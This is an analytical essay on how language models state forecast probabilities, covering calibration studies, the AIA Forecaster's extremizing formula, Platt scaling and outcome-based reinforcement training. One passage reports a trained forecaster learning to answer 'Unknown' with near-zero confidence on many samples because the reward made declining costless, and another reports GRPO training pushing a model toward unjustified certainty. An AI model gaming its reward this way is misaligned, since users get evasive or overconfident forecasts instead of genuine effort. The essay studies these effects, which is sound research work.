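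Halawi and colleagues tried two standard corrections that replace each stated probability with one based on how often such events had happened, and neither improved the system's score. Such a correction should have helped if the model had consistently said 10 percent when it had grounds for 2, so the result suggests that it did not. This may not hold for other forecasters, since a later system, the AIA Forecaster, does use a formula to move its forecasts away from 50 percent.

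In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained small programs called probes to read a model's internal activity and estimate whether its answer would prove correct. They mainly studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained to make forecasts, which answered open-ended questions about the news and stated a probability that its answer was right.

The probe was better calibrated than the model's stated probabilities, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 4.4 percentage points instead of 9.3. But the model's error was overconfidence, as it was right 70 percent of the time when it stated 93 percent confidence. The probe was no better than the stated probabilities at telling right answers from wrong ones, so it may only have learned to scale the model's confidence down.

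GLM-4.5-Air, a general model that the researchers did not train further, is a better example of a model whose internal activity contained useful information missing from its stated confidence. The probe rated a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one 78 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for the model's stated confidence. This makes the third claim possible in principle, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 internally had a lower probability for McCarthy's resignation than the one it stated.

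Sarfati and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that a model's written caution affects its forecast. When they made a larger Eternis model answer without reasoning first, it stated nearly the same confidence as when it reasoned. The McCarthy forecast's remark about not being "excessively confident" could likewise have been a justification for a number the model would have given anyway.

### More confidence about facts after post-training

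If post-training makes models overly cautious, comparing a model before and after it should show this. The best-known comparison is in the GPT-4 report, where OpenAI found that post-training worsened the model's calibration on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions covering 57 subjects. The base and post-trained versions did about equally well on exams, so post-training had changed GPT-4's confidence much more than its knowledge.

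This is weaker support for the hypothesis than it seems. Worse calibration can mean too much confidence as well as too little, and OpenAI warned in the same passage that GPT-4 can be "confidently wrong". The test also used the model's internal probabilities, which can differ from the ones it writes out. Laird, who writes about forecasting global catastrophes, gives an example in a 2023 blog post. A model is asked how likely it is that someone will set foot on Mars by 2030. It writes "90%", but the internal probability it assigns to the text "90%" is 80 percent.

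Some later work suggests that learning from preferences harms calibration more than imitating sample answers does. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one trained to imitate sample answers, and one trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The version trained on preferences was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better. The paper's explanation is that pretraining and imitation penalize a model for wrong probabilities, as the Brier score does, while preference training does not. This explanation would apply whether or not the preferences concerned safety.

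In the same paper, base models that reasoned step by step about mathematics were consistently underconfident. If that also happens with forecasts, a model could be underconfident without any post-training, which would complicate Halawi and colleagues' explanation.

The chat format may also be partly responsible. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that earlier studies tested post-trained models only in that format, so they couldn't separate the effect of the format from the effect of post-training. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that these models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as a user's.

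The evidence of overconfidence is even clearer for factual questions. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, on 284 MMLU questions with 49 different prompts. With the plain prompt, only about 5 percent of answers expressed any certainty or doubt. When the prompts encouraged the models to do so, they expressed confidence in 20 percent of answers and doubt in 14 percent, and only 53 percent of the confident answers were right.

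Zhou and colleagues then looked at where in training the habit arose. The base version of GPT-3 and a version trained on sample answers used more doubtful phrases than confident ones. After RLHF, the pattern reversed.

They also tested a public reward model, the kind that grades answers during RLHF, on questions about capital cities. Plain openings such as "The answer is" scored 4.03 on average, confident openings 0.82 and doubtful ones −1.86. In the human ratings used to train the model, doubtful phrases appeared in 5.02 percent of rejected texts and 4.47 percent of preferred ones. The difference is small, but it means the raters slightly disliked doubt, which is the opposite of what the safety-training hypothesis predicts.

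### Too bold about facts and too timid about forecasts

Raters may want different things from a factual answer than from a forecast. Someone who asks for the capital of Mauritania will find "Nouakchott" more satisfying than "I'm not sure, maybe Nouakchott", but raters may prefer caution in an answer about next year's politics. RLHF could therefore reward confidence on factual questions and hedging on forecasts. Zhou and colleagues' data can't confirm the part about forecasts, because their questions all had known answers.

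A simpler possibility is that the model's confidence doesn't change enough from one question to the next. A 20 percent forecast that McCarthy will resign is the same as being 80 percent sure that he won't. Imagine a model that is 80 percent sure of everything:

| Answer | Stated confidence | How often it is right | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hard factual answer | 80% | 53% | 27 points too confident |
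| "No" to an event with a 1% chance | 80% | 99% | 19 points too timid |

This model is overconfident about facts and underconfident about forecasts, both because its confidence doesn't depend enough on how reliable its answers are. Eternis-Forecaster 8B shows signs of this. When Sarfati and colleagues made its answers more random, the answers contradicted each other more and more often, but its average confidence stayed at about 50 percent.

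If this is the explanation, models should be overconfident on hard forecasting questions, where they are often wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested recent models on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi and found all of them overconfident. Only Claude Opus 4.5 did better than a constant forecast of 40 percent, the overall share of "yes" outcomes, with a Brier score of 0.227 against about 0.24 (lower is better). GPT-5.2, at its highest reasoning setting, had the worst calibration, and its reported results imply a score of about 0.43, far worse than always saying 50 percent.

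A model trained to be cautious about the future would be unlikely to make such forecasts. Results vary between question sets, however, and the Opus models that Li and colleagues tested on Polymarket questions were well calibrated. Timidity therefore doesn't seem to be a general trait of assistant models, and GPT-4's timidity in 2023 may have depended on that system and the questions it was given.

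### Comparing a model with its earlier self

Two recent experiments each tested a model's forecasts before and after training it in forecasting. The starting model either had already been through ordinary post-training or was an existing release with no forecasting training.

*LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) reports results for Phi-4, a small Microsoft model. Before forecasting training, 21 percent of the model's forecasts were below 5 percent, so it had no general aversion to low numbers. After training based on real outcomes, that share rose to 35.7 percent and the Brier score improved from 0.221 to 0.200. A copy trained with shuffled outcomes gave forecasts below 5 percent 20.4 percent of the time, about as often as the original. The real outcomes must therefore have caused the increase, and the better score suggests that many of the new low forecasts were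 justified.

In *Do Your Own Research* (2026), training a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 to search for evidence and forecast reduced its calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128. The trained model submitted forecasts for nearly 100 percent of questions, up from 79 percent. The missing forecasts were not necessarily refusals, since a model can also fail to finish a search.

Neither experiment shows why the original model fell short. Training on outcomes could remove a model's habit of hedging or teach it to interpret evidence better, and either change would produce more low forecasts and a better score.

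Testing the safety-training hypothesis requires comparing a base model with the assistant made from it, as Cho and Koshiyama did, but on questions whose outcomes can be scored. A researcher could give both models the same news articles and questions, preceded by a few completed forecasts so that the base model continues the pattern. If the assistant gives fewer probabilities under 5 percent, and the events to which the base model gives such probabilities rarely happen, post-training has made the assistant use low probabilities too rarely. Testing a third version, with the same post-training but without the safety examples, would show whether those examples caused this.

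## Correcting hedged forecasts by formula: the AIA Forecaster

A developer who thinks a model's forecasts are too cautious can use a formula to move each finished forecast away from 50 percent, without retraining the model. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, November 2025) describes a system that does this, built at the AI laboratory of the investment firm Bridgewater. The paper says that language models "hedge toward 0.5" and that RLHF is the likely cause.

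For example, they write that a model will often give 0.6 when the true probability is 0.85, and that when the outcome is certain, it will often give 0.95 with reasoning such as "unexpected things might happen, and we need to be safe".

An appendix prints two real reasoning traces from OpenAI's o3, in which the adjustments are much smaller:

- **Bonds.** The question was whether an index of US corporate bonds would gain value over the next month. o3 started at 62 percent, noted that the index had risen in about 61 percent of past months, and answered 60. The index rose.
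- **Swimming.** The question was whether César Cielo would still hold the 50-metre freestyle world record a month later. o3 started at 98 percent and took off one point "to hedge these low-but-non-zero unknowns". He kept the record.

In the swimming trace, o3 hedges openly, but only by one percentage point, and the Paris Olympics that month were a good reason to be less sure than usual. The bond forecast was within a point of the historical frequency, so it looks like a sound forecast of an uncertain event that happened to occur. Neither trace contains anything like a drop from 85 to 60.

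Alur and colleagues did not compare a model before and after RLHF, so their explanation is untested. So is the idea that safety training made Halawi and colleagues' system avoid low probabilities. Alur and colleagues did find that changing the prompt hardly reduced the hedging, so they used a formula instead.

### Ten forecasts and a supervisor

The system produces a forecast in three steps:

1. o3 researches the question ten separate times. Each run chooses its own searches, uses the results to decide what to look for next, and ends with a probability.
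2. A supervisor model looks for disagreements among the ten runs and does more searches to settle them, for example by checking how often similar events have happened. If it is highly confident in its revised forecast, the system uses that. Otherwise, the system uses the average of the ten.
3. The formula moves the result away from 50 percent.

Alur and colleagues tested the system on ForecastBench, a benchmark that draws questions from prediction sites and from data series such as share prices. They also had the system forecast 322 questions from a prediction market, each as of five different dates. The table gives Brier scores (lower is better).

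| Forecaster | ForecastBench, 498 questions | ForecastBench, 602 questions | Market questions, 1,610 forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIA Forecaster | 0.108 | 0.110 | 0.126 |
| o3 alone | 0.122 | 0.126 | 0.132 |
| Superforecasters | 0.111 | 0.115 | not tested |
| General public | 0.145 | 0.151 | not tested |
| Market price | not tested | not tested | 0.111 |

The system's small lead over the superforecasters was not statistically significant. The system did worse than the market price, but a mix of about two-thirds market price and one-third AIA forecast scored 0.106, better than either alone.

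These events had already happened, so a search could reveal the outcome. Alur and colleagues estimate that 1.65 percent of search results contained information from after the forecast date, and removing the suspicious results barely changed the score. Metaculus, however, writes in *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of 11 of its analyses, that it distrusts claims of parity with superforecasters that rest on past events. The AIA Forecaster also scored 0.100 on 64 markets that were still open, against the market's 0.111, but 64 questions are too few to show a real difference.

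Parity has become more plausible since then. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that by July 2026 several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. But the human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison depends on statistical extrapolation.

### Multiplying the log odds

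The formula works on log odds, the natural logarithm of an event's odds:

log odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

This is zero at 50 percent, negative below it and positive above it. Alur and colleagues multiply the log odds by √3, or about 1.73, and convert the result back to a probability:

new p = 1 / (1 + e^(−√3 × log odds))

For a forecast of 10 percent, the odds are 0.1 / 0.9 = 0.111 and the log odds are −2.20. Multiplying by √3 gives −3.81, which converts back to 2.2 percent.

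| Original forecast | Log odds | Log odds × √3 | Corrected forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −4.60 | −7.96 | 0.035% |
| 10% | −2.20 | −3.81 | 2.2% |
| 30% | −0.85 | −1.47 | 19% |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.70 | 67% |
| 85% | 1.73 | 3.00 | 95% |
| 95% | 2.94 | 5.10 | 99.4% |

The formula leaves a forecast of 50 percent unchanged, because it multiplies the log-odds, which are zero at 50 percent. It also can't repair the kind of hedging that Alur and colleagues describe. If a model gives 60 percent when 85 is right, the corrected forecast is only 67. Reaching 85 would take a multiplier of about 4.3, which would raise an unhedged forecast of 85 percent to 99.9.

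This is a form of extremizing, and Alur and colleagues show that it is also a special case of Platt scaling, a method that John Platt published in 1999. Platt scaling has a second number, b, which it adds to every forecast's log odds:

new log odds = a × (old log odds) + b

Statisticians usually choose a and b to fit past forecasts and their outcomes. If a is above 1, forecasts move away from 50 percent, and if it is below 1, they move toward it. The constant b moves all forecasts in the same direction, toward either "yes" or "no". Alur and colleagues set b to zero and a to √3, a value they took from a 2022 theoretical paper by Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden on combining experts' forecasts. They didn't fit a to their own test questions because the fitted value might have worked only on those questions.

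The multiplier and the shift correct different errors. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) uses the same equation to distinguish people whose probabilities are too extreme, or not extreme enough, from people whose probabilities are too high or too low across the whole scale. A multiplier doesn't correct the second group's error. Spiro's three models all leaned toward "yes", so their forecasts needed a shift toward "no" at least as much as a multiplier.

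### Hedging by one model or flattening by averaging

On the 498 ForecastBench questions, the score improved at each stage:

| Stage | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One forecast | 0.1182 |
| Average of ten forecasts | 0.1140 |
| With the supervisor | 0.1125 |
| With the correction | 0.1076 |

Alur and colleagues report a score of 0.1076 for both the corrected average and the full system, so the correction improved the score by either 0.0064 or 0.0049 (about 5 percent). Without this modest gain, the system would have scored slightly worse than the superforecasters, who scored 0.1110.

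The gain doesn't show that o3 hedges, because averaging can bring forecasts too close to 50 percent even if no single forecast was hedged. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the older research. In 2014, Jonathan Baron and colleagues gave two reasons for extremizing a group's forecast: individuals may shift their probabilities toward 50 percent, and members of a group may each have information that the others lack.

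Suppose two forecasters both start at 50 percent, and each finds a different piece of evidence that is four times as likely to turn up if the event is going to happen as if it isn't. Each correctly says 80 percent, which is odds of 4 to 1. Someone with both pieces of evidence would multiply the odds to get 16 to 1, or 94 percent. The average of the two forecasts is still 80 percent, although neither forecaster hedged.

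The method of averaging also affects the forecast. Forecasts of 99 and 81 percent average 90 percent, but averaging their log odds and converting back gives 95 percent. Douven describes averaging log odds as a way of extremizing the ordinary average. The AIA Forecaster averages the percentages, so its formula may partly be undoing the effect of this averaging.

Ten runs of o3 have less independent information than ten people would, because the runs share weights and search tools. But each run does its own searches and can find different articles, so Baron's second reason could still apply.

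The superforecasters' results are a problem for the RLHF explanation. Alur and colleagues found that a multiplier of 1.72, almost exactly √3, would most improve the superforecasters' median forecasts, even though these people had not been through RLHF. The best multiplier for the AIA Forecaster was higher, at 2.27, so the model may hedge somewhat more than they do. In the 2023 tournament that GPT-4 entered, the human crowd would also have scored better with more extreme forecasts, while GPT-4 would not.

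Finding the best multiplier for single o3 forecasts, before any averaging, would separate the two causes. If that multiplier were well above 1, the model itself would be hedging. Alur and colleagues report the correction only for combined forecasts.

### Different questions, different errors

Some models need the opposite correction. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) tested single forecasts on 1,614 questions from Metaculus and Polymarket and found them overconfident. They fitted a version of Platt scaling to earlier questions, which improved Claude Sonnet 4's score from 0.146 to 0.129. Multiplying the log odds by √3 would have made these forecasts more overconfident. An improvement from Platt scaling is therefore evidence of hedging only if the fitted parameters show that it moved the forecasts away from 50%.

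The fitted correction also failed on a new source of questions. On 3,208 questions from the prediction market Kalshi, it worsened the score of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B from 0.238 to 0.251, about the same as always saying 50 percent. The correction may reflect how often events happen on Metaculus and Polymarket, which would not carry over to Kalshi. Alur and colleagues had a milder version of this problem. When they fitted Platt scaling to Halawi and colleagues' questions instead of using √3, the ForecastBench score improved by only 0.0036, a little over half the improvement with √3.

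In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) found that his system tended to be overconfident on ForecastBench questions from Polymarket and underconfident on those from DBnomics, a database of economic and other statistics. The underconfidence may have little to do with language models, because in his main tests a simple statistical program made the DBnomics forecasts.

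Murphy tried ordinary Platt scaling and a version with a separate b for each source. Both helped slightly in early tests with Kimi K2.5, but neither brought a clear overall improvement when the system used Gemini 3.1 Pro. Separate values of b are a poor way to correct overconfidence on one source and underconfidence on another, because they only shift each source's forecasts toward "yes" or "no". That correction would need different multipliers.

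The difficulty of the questions may explain some of the variation. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on questions with known answers. The models tended to be overconfident on a set of hard logic problems from law school admission tests, where they were right 59 percent of the time, and underconfident on easier science and English questions, so one multiplier can't correct both. The model that Khaitan and colleagues asked to prove conjectures is an extreme case. Its forecasts were far too high and none was below 50 percent, so the AIA formula would raise nearly all of them. Applying the formula to the average forecast in each band would worsen the Brier score from 0.35 to about 0.42.

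Models trained on outcomes seem to need less correction of any kind. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), Platt scaling improved the scores of four untrained models by 0.077 to 0.102, but those of three trained models by at most 0.007. One untrained model, Qwen3 without reasoning, still scored 0.23 after the correction, so it must have scored above 0.30 before. Forecasts that score worse than 0.25 are too far from 50 percent on average, the reverse of hedging.

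Results from Metaculus's tournaments for AI forecasters suggest that forecasts near the middle of the scale may need extremizing, while those near the ends may need capping. Platt scaling improved the bots' scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016. But among the prize winners, those whose bots capped their forecasts at a minimum and maximum tended to do better. A cap does the opposite of extremizing at the ends of the scale. It protects against the occasional misread article or invented fact that makes a bot almost certain of something false. A floor of 2 percent, which Murphy's system also uses, would prevent the AIA formula from lowering a forecast of 1 percent to 0.035 percent.

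### Correcting a 10 percent chance of catastrophe

The median answer of the 241 models that Kauk asked about AI catastrophe was 10 percent. The AIA formula, which uses a multiplier of √3, would reduce that to 2.2 percent. A multiplier of 2.27, which best fit the AIA Forecaster's own results, would reduce it to 0.7 percent. Using the larger multiplier improved the ForecastBench score only modestly, but here it would cut the estimated risk to about a third of what √3 gives.

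Both cuts assume that the models' forecasts are too close to 50 percent. For a rare event, a hedged forecast is too high, so a model that hedged about extinction would be exaggerating the danger. This is easy to get backwards because people also call a model cautious when it avoids alarming answers. If post-training had taught models to play down frightening risks, their 10 percent would be too low, and the formula would lower it further. If their log odds were too extreme by a factor of √3, the right correction would be to divide them by √3, which gives 22 percent.

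The models may also be repeating published polls. If so, there is no lower estimate behind their 10 percent for the formula to recover. The formula would turn the AI researchers' own median of 5 percent into 0.6 percent, though AI Impacts has argued against reading the researchers' answers as if they meant a much smaller number.

The argument about pooling information doesn't support the cut either, because it depends on the probability the forecasters started from. Suppose two forecasters begin with a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, and each finds separate evidence that raises it to 10 percent. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 11, from 1:99 to 11:99. Together they multiply the odds by 121, which gives 121:99, or 55 percent. Extremizing should therefore raise these forecasts, but the AIA formula lowers them to about 2 percent because it treats 50 percent as the starting point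 for every question. Neither 2 nor 55 percent is a good estimate of the real risk, especially as the 241 models learned from much of the same text and have little separate evidence to combine.

The formula's record on resolved questions does not justify applying it to Kauk's question. The market questions in Alur and colleagues' test all resolved within about seven weeks in spring 2025. News often settles such questions before the deadline, and a model that stays at 80 percent after a decisive report is plainly underconfident. Kauk's question had no deadline and could not have been settled by any report, and the models had no access to news.

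Even for ordinary events, the test provides little evidence about forecasts of 10 percent. Most of the improvement came from forecasts of 20 to 40 percent and 60 to 80 percent. Cutting a forecast from 10 to 2.2 percent improves the Brier score by less than 0.01 if the event doesn't happen and worsens it by 0.15 if it does. On average, the cut helps only if such events happen less than about 6.1 percent of the time, which is halfway between the two forecasts. A multiplier could be right for the middle of the scale and badly wrong at 10 percent with hardly any effect on the overall score.

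Researchers can't fit a better multiplier to data on human extinction, because humanity has never gone extinct. Every outcome would be "no", so the fitted formula would push every forecast toward zero, whether the true risk was 10 percent or one in a million. But they could collect 100 dated questions about AI progress to which models give a 10 percent chance. About ten of the events should happen if the models are right, and about two if the AIA formula is right. The results would show whether the models' forecasts tend to be too high or too low on one kind of long-range question about AI, but not whether the same is true for extinction.

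## Models trained on how events turned out

Outcome-based training rewards a model when its probabilities score well against what happened. This changes the model itself, unlike the AIA Forecaster's formula, which adjusts a forecast after the model has made it. Outcome-based training also gives the model no sample forecasts to imitate, whereas Halawi and colleagues trained GPT-4 to imitate forecasts that had beaten the crowd's.

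### The Brier score as a reward

The training repeats four steps:

1. Researchers take a question that resolved after the model's knowledge cutoff and usually add news from before the outcome.
2. The model reasons about the question and states a probability, typically several times over.
3. A program compares each probability p with the outcome y (1 or 0) and gives a reward of −(p − y)², which is the Brier score with a minus sign.
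4. An algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the better-scoring answers more likely.

Suppose the evidence on some kind of question supports a forecast of 70 percent. The table shows how much reward the model loses with each of three answers.

| Forecast | Loss if it happens | Loss if it does not | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.294 |

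Training penalizes the model by 0.04 on average for a needless answer of 50 percent and by 0.084 for a false answer of 99 percent. Sounding sensible doesn't reduce either penalty, though it might improve a human rater's score.

These averages only emerge over many questions. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) gives the example of an event with a 1 in 6 chance, like rolling a six. If the six comes up, the correct forecast has a loss of 0.69 and a forecast of 100 percent has a loss of zero, so that training step pushes the model in the wrong direction. A news event happens only once, so the correction must come from other questions that the model treats as similar.

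The reward also reinforces whatever reasoning came before a lucky forecast. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, warns that scoring against a single outcome can lead to reasoning that merely rationalizes that outcome.

### A small model and 10,000 Polymarket questions

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (May 2025), Turtel, Franklin and colleagues applied this method to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small reasoning model with 14 billion parameters. They collected 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket. For each question, they picked a random date when it was open and gave the model news headlines from before that date. In a second set of runs, they added about 100,000 program-generated questions.

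The model saw each question only once, in chronological order. The researchers avoided repeats because a model that sees a question again after learning its outcome can memorize the answer. During training, a reply with no readable probability received the full penalty of 1.0, four times the penalty for an answer of 50 percent. Refusing was therefore never better than giving a number, however uncertain the model was.

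The test used 1,265 later questions. Calibration error here is the average gap without squaring, and lower is better in both columns.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Trained with ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Trained with modified GRPO | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

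The models trained with two algorithms, ReMax and GRPO, were better calibrated than o1, a much larger model, and the ReMax version was also significantly more accurate. Both were still well behind the market. In a simulation that bet one share on every question, the ReMax version made $52 on $433 of bets. Nearly all the profit came from questions where the market probability was between 40 and 60 percent. Where the market was highly confident, the model was no better than chance at betting against it.

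### Three runs and their extreme forecasts

Turtel and colleagues also counted how many forecasts fell in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale. A model that spread its forecasts evenly from 0 to 100 percent would have 20 percent of them there.

| Training | Forecasts in the outer tenths | Other faults |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO, no safeguards | 39.3% | Many forecasts of exactly 0 or 100% |
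| Modified GRPO, no safeguards | 7.9% | Chinese mixed into English, gibberish |
| With safeguards and the larger question set | 13.1% | Some broken phrases |

Asked whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times during an appearance with Emmanuel Macron, the model trained with standard GRPO called the chance "almost zero" and answered 0.000. On another question it wrote "unless I'm missing something, the probability is 1". The possibility of missing something should have kept the probability below 1, but the disclaimer had no effect on the number.

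The difference between the first two runs comes from one step in group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples several answers to each question and subtracts their average reward from each answer's reward. The standard version then divides the result by the standard deviation of those rewards, a step the modified version omits.

For example, suppose an event has a 90 percent chance of happening, and the model answers 90 percent half the time and 100 percent the other half. The table shows the training signal for the 100 percent answers. A positive number makes those answers more common.

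| | Event happens | Event does not happen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the division | +0.005 | −0.095 | −0.005 |
| With the division | +1 | −1 | +0.8 |

The division makes a narrow win count as much as a disastrous loss. The bolder answer wins most often, so the model learns to answer with certainty. Without the division, one large loss outweighs nine small gains, and the model learns to avoid 100 percent.

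Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, derive the general rule for large groups of answers. Standard GRPO pulls the model toward a distorted target, in which each outcome's probability is divided by the spread of rewards when that outcome occurs and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. In the example, the spreads are 0.005 and 0.095, so the target moves from 90 to 99.4 percent. In other cases, the distortion can flatten forecasts rather than make them overconfident.

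Their experiments produced overconfidence. They trained the same model with and without the division, using a logarithmic score as the reward, and tested both versions on questions with several possible answers. The two versions picked the right outcome about equally often, but the one trained with the division scored 0.779 and the other 0.687 (lower is better). The model had scored 0.731 before training, so training with the division made its probabilities worse.

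It is less clear whether training corrected any excess caution in the forecasts of Turtel and colleagues' model. They don't report the share of extreme forecasts before training, and the model's original calibration error could have come from forecasts that were too extreme. The experiment with Phi-4 did record a baseline, and training on outcomes led to more low forecasts and a better score.

The 7.9 percent figure is not necessarily better than the 39.3 percent figure, because many Polymarket questions are nearly settled before they close, and a good forecaster may often need to answer 3 or 97 percent. The rise to 13.1 percent is hard to explain because that run changed both the data and the safeguards. The safeguards penalized foreign-language passages, gibberish and missing explanations, none of which is directly connected to extreme probabilities.

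Training for too long can have a similar effect. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that forecasts may drift toward 0 or 100 percent after enough passes through the data. It says this likely means the model is no longer really searching and reasoning, and suggests stopping training early.

### AlphaBet and "reflexive hedging"

Ye and colleagues, from the Georgia Institute of Technology and Amazon, built AlphaBet to train a model to look for evidence as well as state probabilities. Its instructions include the sentence "Both overconfidence and reflexive hedging cost you." They also rule out "Uncertain" as an answer and forbid probabilities of 0 or 1 unless the outcome is truly impossible or certain.

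Ye and colleagues started with GLM-4.5-Air, released in July 2025, and trained it on 1,028 Polymarket events with forecast dates from August 2025 to February 2026. They chose several dates before each event's outcome. For each date, the model could search an archive of news published up to then, read articles and run calculations before giving a probability for every possible answer. The model made 16 attempts per date, and the researchers compared each attempt's reward with the average of the 16, without the harmful division.

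The Brier scores below are the sum of the squared errors for all possible answers, so they range from 0 to 2. A forecast of 50 percent on a yes-or-no question scores 0.5. Forecast-Dojo and FutureX are sets of questions about events from March 2026 onward.

| Forecaster | Forecast-Dojo, right answers | Forecast-Dojo, Brier | FutureX, right answers | FutureX, Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chance for every answer | 22.9% | 0.771 | 30.6% | 0.680 |
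| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 41.6% | 0.731 | 51.3% | 0.612 |
| AlphaBet | 50.5% | 0.626 | 57.9% | 0.528 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high effort | 50.0% | 0.624 | 58.9% | 0.497 |

Training brought GLM-4.5-Air close to a much stronger commercial model. To find out what had improved, Ye and colleagues gave the trained and untrained versions the same articles. The trained version scored better by about 0.06. Switching to the articles AlphaBet had found, while keeping the same model to read them, improved scores by only 0.011 to 0.016. Most of the gain therefore came from getting better at turning evidence into probabilities.

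That could mean less hedging, but the study didn't compare how far the model's forecasts were from an even split before and after training, or how often it gave very low probabilities. The warning in the instructions can't explain the gain, because the untrained model worked in the same setup, apparently with the same instructions. In Schoenegger and colleagues' experiments, warnings and encouragement of this kind had little effect.

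One result suggests that the untrained GLM-4.5-Air's main fault on these questions was overconfidence rather than excessive hedging. Without articles to read, it scored 0.801, slightly worse than the 0.771 for treating every answer as equally likely. A model that leaned the right way but hedged too much would have beaten 0.771. The trained version scored 0.765 without articles, though the margins of error overlap.

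### A reward that taught a model to answer "Unknown"

Outcome-based training can also produce something close to a refusal. For *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (2025), Nikhil Chandak and colleagues trained a small model, OpenForecaster, on about 52,000 questions, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister. The model had to give an answer and the probability that it was right. When they used only a Brier-style reward, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence on 40 percent of samples, according to the project's summary, *OpenForecaster*.

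This happened because of how answers were rewarded. At a stated confidence of u, a right answer earned 1 − (1 − u)² and a wrong one earned −u², so an answer with zero confidence earned nothing either way. A model with a 5 percent chance of naming the right person would earn only 0.05², or 0.0025, on average by trying and stating its confidence honestly, so it had almost no reason to try.

Chandak and colleagues fixed this by adding 1 point for every right answer. In the example, trying to answer then scores 0.0525 on average, while "Unknown" still scores 0. Turtel and colleagues' yes-or-no format gave the worst possible reward to every reply without a number, so a model gained nothing by declining. Whether a trained forecaster declines to answer therefore depends partly on the reward for declining.

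### Level with superforecasters, with an old human baseline

ForecastBench asks models 500 forecasting questions every two weeks. In October 2025 its organizers, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported that the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101 and superforecasters scored 0.081, where lower is better (*How well can large language models predict the future?*). Extending the trend, they expected models to match superforecasters in November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028.

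According to *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the best of the systems that had matched superforecasters by July 2026 came from Cassi AI, followed by entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction sites. But the superforecasters still ranked first on the overall leaderboard that month, according to *AI Reaches Human Superforecaster Range* by Lightning Rod Labs, the company behind the Polymarket experiment.

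Cassi's lead on those questions may come partly from market prices, which ForecastBench supplies to some models. In 2025, GPT-4.5 mostly copied those prices, and its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to measuring new systems against human forecasts from 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the result, but the Forecasting Research Institute accepts that its own extrapolation grows less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

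Metaculus avoids this problem by having people and bots answer the same questions in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.935). Four of the professionals still did better than every individual bot. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap between the teams had been 20 points.

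Outcome-based training doesn't seem to be the main reason for this progress. According to the Institute, Cassi's system writes search queries, gathers news and combines several models' forecasts. In *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (March 2026), the forecasting company Mantic wrote that the most successful systems so far had used general models with good research tools. To Mantic's knowledge, nobody had trained those models specifically to forecast.

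Mantic then trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b this way, on about 10,000 questions of the form "Will [event] occur before [date]?" The model's score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, on a scale where always saying 50 percent earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. The new score was slightly higher than those of the best general models.

### Asking a trained forecaster about AI

No published test seems to compare answers about AGI or human extinction from a model trained on outcomes with those from the model it was built from. The closest case is in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, where the blogger Scott Alexander describes asking two commercial systems for the probability of a treaty between the US and China to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centers. FutureSearch's system gave 1 percent and Preseen's gave 2.2 percent.

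Both systems readily gave a number, but such products are usually general models with a research program built around them, so they are closer to prompted forecasters than to models trained on outcomes. The question was about politics rather than an AI milestone, and Alexander had no ordinary assistant's answer for comparison. He didn't accept the numbers, because he thought the question was unlike those on which such systems have been shown to do well.

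The missing comparison would be easy to make. OpenForecaster and Qwen3 8B, the model it was built from, are both public, and Kauk's extinction question costs about a cent per call. If Qwen3 gave 10 percent, like the median assistant, and OpenForecaster gave 2 percent, training on outcomes would have changed the answer, but it would still be unclear whether the new answer was better.

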